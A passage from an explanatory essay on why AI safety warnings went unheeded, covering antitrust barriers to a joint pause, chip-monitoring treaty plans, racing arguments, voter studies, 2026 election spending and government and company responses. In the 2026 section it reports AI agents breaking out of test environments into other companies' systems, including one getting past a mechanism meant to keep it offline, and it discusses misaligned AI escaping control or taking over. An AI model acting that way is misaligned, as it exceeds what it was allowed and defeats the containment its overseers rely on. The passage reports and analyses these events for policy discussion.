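Companies could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that this would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the people at risk have no part in the companies' business. Even so, a company's lawyers might advise against risking years of litigation and triple damages.

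The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on agreements between competitors, and could use the inquiry to explain when a safety pause is acceptable. Felstead thinks the best solution is a law requiring a pause, because companies that stop on Congress's orders are not conspiring. He opposes a general antitrust exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

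Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause, but it doesn't explain why no company slowed down on its own when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023, because the law would have allowed that. Felstead thinks each company doubted that the others would follow.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

Companies and countries need a way to check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the most detailed plan. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would monitor the specialised chips needed to train AI. Monitoring is possible in principle because frontier training takes thousands of these expensive chips, and few companies can make them.

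The plan would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². By the plan's estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover some new models no larger than existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

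Chips are easier to monitor than ideas. As algorithms improve, a developer can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, and might eventually produce a dangerous one below the limit. The plan therefore bans some research too, but inspectors would have to rely on sources such as interviews and whistleblowers to find out who was doing it. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will get harder as more chips spread around the world, and admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

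Even checks that miss some cheating might be enough. When L is 30 in the two-firm game, a firm needs only a 41 per cent chance that its rival will go slowly to prefer going slowly itself, and imperfect checks could provide that. But this depends on how much a firm could gain by cheating successfully. If a firm that raced alone got 12 instead of 9, racing would again be the better choice whatever the other did, even with L at 30. A country that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting power over everyone else will want far better checks than one that expects a temporary lead.

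### China, and whether the race is real

The usual argument against an American slowdown is that China would not slow down too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

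These estimates are a reason against a long pause by the United States alone. They are a much weaker objection to an agreement that includes China, and they are compatible with a short American pause. A country that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be ahead. An individual American company has less time to spare, because its closest rivals may be other American companies.

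*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the argument for racing: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other country is racing for it or likely to start. People who accept all four tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race no matter what the other does.

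Some supporters of racing also deny that going slowly would be much safer. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to align them, and such models could do some of the research. If so, a slowdown would delay safety work as well as the danger. This is a serious objection to any argument that assumes a slower race is safer, including the two-firm game. It is less convincing against a plan to stop training larger models while researchers study the ones they have.

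Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate the losers, and argue that the winner would face many of the same dangers as everyone else. A misaligned AGI could escape its owner's control. If other countries expected AGI to give its owner complete domination, they might go to war to stop that country from getting it. Most importantly, a country's actions affect whether its rivals race. Racing makes them more likely to do so, but an offer of cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, may persuade them not to.

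They also denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, although many people talked as if it were. The US government's AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title, and OpenAI had cited competition with China when it argued against certain rules on copyrighted material. This suggests that the race is partly a story rivals tell to justify going fast.

However, the story that others are racing can start a race even if it is false. In an assurance game, a firm that wrongly thinks its rival is determined to race will race too, which gives the rival good reason to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also define racing narrowly, counting a country or company only if its main aim is to speed up and reach AGI before the others. A company that cuts testing to win customers from its competitors would not count, but it would create much the same danger. The employees who signed the July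 letter were describing pressure they see at work, and they had little to gain by inventing it.

The people who run AI companies benefit from saying they are trapped in a race, because it excuses decisions they may want to make anyway. Their response to proposed rules is better evidence of whether they want to slow down than their descriptions of the race. A company that feels trapped should welcome a rule that slows it and all its rivals equally. If it cites the race to oppose such a rule, it probably wants to keep racing. This test works less well for a national law, because a company could object that the law would not bind competitors in China. An agreement that included China would remove that objection.

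## Why elected governments act late

A government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory, so no company has to trust its rivals to slow down. Most Americans say they want safety rules for AI, though few call AI the country's most important problem. Politicians seeking re-election may still see little to gain from writing those rules, partly because voters rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented.

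### Credit for a disaster that doesn't happen

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and votes in nearly all 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. It tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there in the previous three years, allowing for national swings and lasting differences between counties.

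Healy and Malhotra found that spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, while spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimate that an extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief.

Preparedness did reduce damage, however. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two presidential terms (about $6.7 million) cut damage in the next term by 0.105 per cent (about $49.4 million), or about $7 for each dollar spent. Their estimate rose to about $15 when they included later years and allowed for interest and for flood defences wearing out. The usual margin of error around the $7 figure runs from less than $2 to about $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The figure is also an average, and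 the next project might do less good than those the government had already chosen.

The government's budget reflected what won votes more than what reduced damage. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra found that disaster spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years, which suggests that voters don't simply have short memories. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals. Relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Preventing an AI catastrophe is also a shared benefit, and a regulator's tests of a model don't pay voters directly.

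Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent said prevention should come first and 20 per cent said relief should. Participants also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief, even though participants read that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

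People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for referendums. They found 11 between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve spending solely on preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums of that type. Some of the votes took place soon after a disaster, and legislators may have avoided asking voters when they expected to lose.

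The two sets of results are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. The researchers told survey participants what each governor had spent, and a referendum puts the question directly to voters. In a presidential election, few people know how much the government has spent on their local flood defences. Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence for this explanation. In the late 1990s the federal government gave 57 communities well-publicised grants to prepare for disasters. Compared with the previous election, the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. They warn that other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

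Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise preparedness, so voters still don't hear about it.

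For AI, this suggests that a government would gain more votes from prevention that people can see. If a mandatory test found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the regulator published the result and blocked the release, a politician could cite the decision at the next election. A rule that led the company to fix the problem quietly might protect people just as well without winning any votes.

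### Paying now for a benefit later

Preventing a distant harm usually means asking people to give something up first. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews describe an experiment in which Americans considered a plan for Social Security, the country's public pension. The plan would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now, to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts when the programme ran short of money. Some participants read that this would otherwise happen in five years, and others that it would happen in 40. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher in the five-year group.

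The delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government, and it mattered less when participants heard that the reform was a simple matter of bookkeeping. People mostly doubted that politicians would still keep the promise decades later. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people cared less about the distant future or expected to be dead by then.

*Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) reports a later experiment that proposed a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges, and varied who would run the project. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would be in charge than when Congress would. Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments in charge as with Congress. Setting the money aside in a dedicated fund also helped, but giving the decisions to unelected, non-partisan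 officials did little to reassure people.

The last result suggests that handing AI rules to independent experts may not win public support for them. The experiment was about budgets, though, and people may feel differently about engineers who test a product for safety.

British evidence also suggests that people will wait for a large enough benefit. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2026), 2,405 people chose between pairs of imaginary policies that differed in cost, the number of lives saved and how soon the benefits would arrive. People preferred earlier benefits. Those aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy whose benefits would arrive in 50 years than one whose benefits would arrive within ten. But the number of lives saved mattered more than the timing, and people did not especially favour benefits that would arrive before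 their own deaths.

Participants could take the number of lives as given, but real voters hear experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all. Voters also have little trust in the people who would have to prevent it, and this distrust may matter more than how far away the danger is.

Unlike a petrol tax, mandatory safety testing of frontier AI models would cost most voters nothing directly, and many would welcome the slower development that might result. Voters' reluctance to pay therefore can't be the main obstacle. The cost would fall on a few rich, well-organised companies.

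### When few voters are watching

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $30 to each of 340 million Americans. Americans would gain about $10 billion in total and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But it would still make sense for each company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop it, while hardly any citizen would spend an afternoon supporting it for the sake of $30.

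Politicians risk few votes by siding with the companies when few people base their vote on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on political science research according to which elites and institutions, rather than public opinion, mainly determine policy on issues that get little public attention. They expected this to favour technology companies in the United States unless the public mobilised.

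The 2026 midterm elections gave organised groups a chance to use that advantage. Much of their money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

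Two networks with opposite aims spent this money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Money from the AI industry therefore supported both sides of the argument over regulation.

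The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, according to Sledge's analysis of official filings. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. By Stan's figures, Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

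Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept one author of a safety law out of Congress but didn't get an opponent of safety laws elected. Public First lost despite having the larger budget.

Neither network clearly changed the results in November. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. But Democrats won control of Congress in that election, so many of those candidates would probably have lost whatever the networks spent. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

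Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who win, but they can raise this share by backing people who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI networks. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. To measure the money's effect, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without it, but the networks did not choose their races at random.

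Money could also influence politicians who never become targets. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend over $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in any election result. White thinks that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from this sort of fear, and that the industry's losses have weakened that fear. The industry helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won.

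The AI networks also became more cautious as the public grew angrier. Sledge reports that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that observers think the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. This fits the theory that organised groups have most influence when voters are not paying attention. The networks may also have favoured primaries because fewer people vote in them, so the same money can reach a larger share of voters.

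### Acting too early or too late

Even a politician who wants to regulate AI and doesn't fear its lobbyists has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

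In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei applies this dilemma to AI. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and he argues that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Even so, Amodei defends the decision not to impose detailed safety requirements in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected then that AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written at that time could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary rules. When the list of requirements is fixed, those that matter little can take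 up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own rules.

An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a law passed today has a 30 per cent chance of covering the danger that turns out to matter, and a law passed in three years, with better evidence, has an 80 per cent chance. Either law helps only if it is in force when the danger arrives. The table gives the chance that the right law is in place in time.

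| Chance that the danger arrives within three years | Law today, never revised | Law in three years | Law today, revised in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 70% | 30% | 24% | 45% |

If legislators can never revise the law, they should wait unless the danger has more than about a 63 per cent chance of coming first. Someone who expects slow progress in AI can therefore favour waiting without being careless. Acting now is better in every row if legislators can revise the law later. The example leaves out the harm that a bad law does in the meantime, such as delaying useful medicines or leading people to think the problem is solved. It also assumes that legislators will still be able to pass a law in three years.

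The other half of Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology becomes harder to control once it is established, and the evidence for this in AI is mixed. AI companies are much richer than they were in 2023, and the first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. But Amodei thinks that visible dangers and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to action. A technology can become harder to control for economic reasons while the political will to control it grows.

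By June 2026 Amodei thought governments should wait no longer. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had shown that frontier models posed a real risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. He proposed rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block any model that failed. He still opposed writing stricter rules for dangers that had not yet appeared, and he worried that the steps governments were taking were at least a year behind the technology.

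Some measures avoid much of the dilemma because they are meant to gather evidence. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) argues that Congress should require companies to report serious incidents during internal testing and to keep the records. Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. Two outside organisations investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, but OpenAI decided whether and when they could investigate and how much they could see. A government that wants to wait for better evidence should find a reporting requirement easy to accept, because without one the companies decide how much evidence there will be.

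### Why data centres win votes

Voters have shown far less patience with data centres than with AI in general. On 3 November 2026, 41 measures on data centres appeared on local ballots in ten states. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and some towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned all data centres.

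The 40 victories make the country look more united than it is, because such measures tend to appear where many residents already object. Still, opposition is broad. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

Candidates also used the issue. Brown called his opponent in Ohio "the face of data centers", and Graham's opponent in South Carolina nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas the winning candidate for senator wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, and the winning candidate for governor called for a moratorium. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win. It may have helped, but these candidates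 were all Democrats in a good year for Democrats, and voters ranked the economy well above AI.

The objections to data centres are mostly about daily life. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity bills, land use and local control, and Trapnell adds water and noise. Residents can check most of these for themselves, without choosing between experts or imagining something that has never happened. Voting down a data centre also prevents the harm, so they don't have to trust a politician's promise about the 2030s.

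A town can also keep data centres out by banning them, whatever the next town does. But it can't protect itself from an AI system that escapes human control, and even a national law would cover only some of the companies that might build one. People who feel powerless over AI in general can therefore still do something about a local data centre.

Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, opponents will not be satisfied when AI companies pay for the rise in electricity prices, as Anthropic has promised to do. If opposition falls sharply where companies keep such promises, people were probably worried about their bills. Researchers could also compare opposition to data centres with opposition to warehouses or factories that use as much land and power but are unrelated to AI.

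People may vote on other concerns about AI if they can connect them with someone they know. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the best-known warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Searches don't measure how people vote, but the timing suggests that news of one family's loss can interest people in regulation more than a warning about all of humanity.

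The New York primary is the best counterexample. Both leading candidates campaigned on AI safety, so they evidently thought it would help them, or at least not hurt. But this was one district, where an unusual amount of money was spent on telling voters about AI, so it doesn't show that campaigning on AI safety would help candidates elsewhere.

Anger about data centres could still help people who fear a catastrophe by making politicians less afraid of the industry. But the measures voters passed in November only restrict where companies can build, and set no requirements for the models they train. A developer that loses a site in Ohio can train the same model in another state without any extra testing.

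## What followed each round of warnings

The data-centre measures of November 2026 set no rules for AI models, but by then governments and companies had been responding to warnings about those models for more than three years. Their record is the most direct test of whether anyone ignored the warnings. Officials and executives granted some of what people asked for in 2023, in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026. They mostly granted the requests that were easiest to meet, and later reversed some of those concessions.

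### 2023: no pause, but a summit

No company announced the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for in March 2023. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so OpenAI may have come close to doing what the letter asked without meaning to. But the letter had asked for a verifiable pause, and nobody outside OpenAI could verify this one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Google kept training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and released it in December.

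The letter's signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of the largest collections of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research, but these requests got less attention. Governments took up several of them within a year. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would have outside experts test their models before release. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests.

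The Bletchley Park summit opened two days later. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This came close to what the extinction statement had called for, which was only that leaders treat the danger as a priority. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes to test new models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to set their own threshold for intolerable risk, publish it, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below it.

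President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal reporting requirement. Within five months, the US and British governments had both taken the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. The institutes kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their work changed less than the new names suggest. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, one of the firmest promises any company had made.

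It is hard to tell how much of this the public warnings caused. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, but he had met three of its signatories, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the week before the statement came out. That private meeting may have influenced him more than the statement did, and he might have held a summit anyway because ChatGPT was so popular. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told AP that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

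### 2024 and 2025: national governments retreat and states legislate

In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess these models for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law requires disclosure, but its supporters had to give up the more expensive requirements for outside auditors and the ability to shut models down.

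Between those two decisions, national leaders met in Paris in February 2025 for what the French hosts called the AI Action Summit, where President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment. Bengio and his colleagues had published the first *International AI Safety Report* less than two weeks earlier, so the delegates almost certainly knew of the warning. Vice President JD Vance told them that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, though for different reasons. The British government complained that the declaration said too little about national security. Of the four steps, ranking seems to have failed in Paris, since most leaders put growth first without denying the danger. The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

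In October 2025, a Future of Life Institute statement called for a ban on superintelligence, but no government adopted one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law two months later, but the legislature had passed it in June, before the statement. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed only after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, which does not prohibit such releases. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

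Federal politicians have tried to undo state laws like these. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of these laws, but it began before the warnings. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as sorting job applications. Legislators added most of the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company that earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year could be fined up to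 about $2 billion, far above California's maximum.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. The postponed duties concern AI used in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which are much closer to what people had warned about, had already taken effect and remained in force.

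### 2026: break-ins, a resignation and an essay

In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. Nothing had visibly gone wrong yet, but that changed in stages. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, which no administration had done before.

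On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often a released product would do the same. But OpenAI's model also got past a mechanism the company had built to keep it off the internet. By late September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour that month.

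Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His figure is a personal estimate, but he made it while working at Anthropic and knowing what the company was doing about the problem.

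Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for slowing down. He conceded that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

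He compared the outside evaluators in his plan to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Companies could keep training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

### Washington's response

Trump replied two days later that the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

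Trump meant that question to raise suspicion, but asking for rules that would ruin one's own company is, if anything, a sign of sincerity. His complaint also contradicts the charge of regulatory capture, because a rule cannot both ruin the largest developers and enrich them.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. These statements could have made belief in the danger a test of party loyalty, as happened with climate change in the United States. That had not happened by late September, when most Republicans still told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was moving too fast.

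Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

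The signatories disagreed with the administration about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the document only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The document also left open the possibility of later laws.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump said it would protect Americans and keep the country ahead in AI, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that he did not say what powers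 it would have. The force can study dangers without stated powers, but nobody yet knows whether it can stop a company from doing anything.

Trump's tone softened further in November. Early in the month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". In two months he had gone from denying the danger to accepting some of it, while his opposition to binding rules hardly changed. His response to the warning had moved from the second of the four steps to the fourth and stopped there.

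### A bill in Congress and a British proposal

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the closest any national legislators had come to granting the October 2025 request. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on safety systems at OpenAI.

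*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than the term suggests. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would describe a system that only matches humans as AGI rather than superintelligence. A legislator who wanted to ban only systems far beyond human ability could therefore reasonably vote against the bill.

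Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, which makes a hearing more likely, but Trump could still veto anything that passed.

In a speech on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far this is a plan to negotiate. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the compact could delay domestic rules as well as lead to them.

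The United States and China have made a smaller start. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay, but he calls for much more in his own plan, including international coordination on safety.

### What the companies did

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In September he endorsed Amodei's call, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". He also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Karpf notes that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan too. Microsoft published a code of conduct intended to keep humans in control of AI.

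On the day of the White House accord, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a clearer example of ignored warnings than anything governments did, because the people warned had the power to act and the harm followed within months.

Anthropic kept its one unconditional promise. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators have started work at the company. He also outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace of development. Only the last two would limit development directly.

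Both companies still released new flagship models in November, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked them as the two most capable models available. The companies had probably done much of the training before September, so the releases do not show that they sped up after calling for a slowdown. But neither company held back a finished model, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay to its next model only after Fable 5.2 was on sale.

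### Whether warnings or incidents moved officials

A response that follows a warning may have another cause. Officials may have started work before the warning, as the European Commission and New York's legislators had. Or the same development, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do, may prompt both the warning and the response. To show that a warning mattered, we would need to know what officials would have done without it. That is hard to judge for 2026, when the warnings and the incidents came almost together.

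Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. In Thomas Birkland's definition, the event is also fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. The break-ins fit most of this definition. They were sudden and new, affected a few identifiable organisations, and suggested worse to come. They fit the requirement of simultaneous discovery less well, because the developers investigated first and then chose what to tell everyone else, whereas an oil company can't decide when people will notice a spill on a beach.

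The dates offer some evidence about what prompted each response:

| Event in 2026 | Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in (21 July) | Days after Coxon resigned (8 September) |
|---|---|---|
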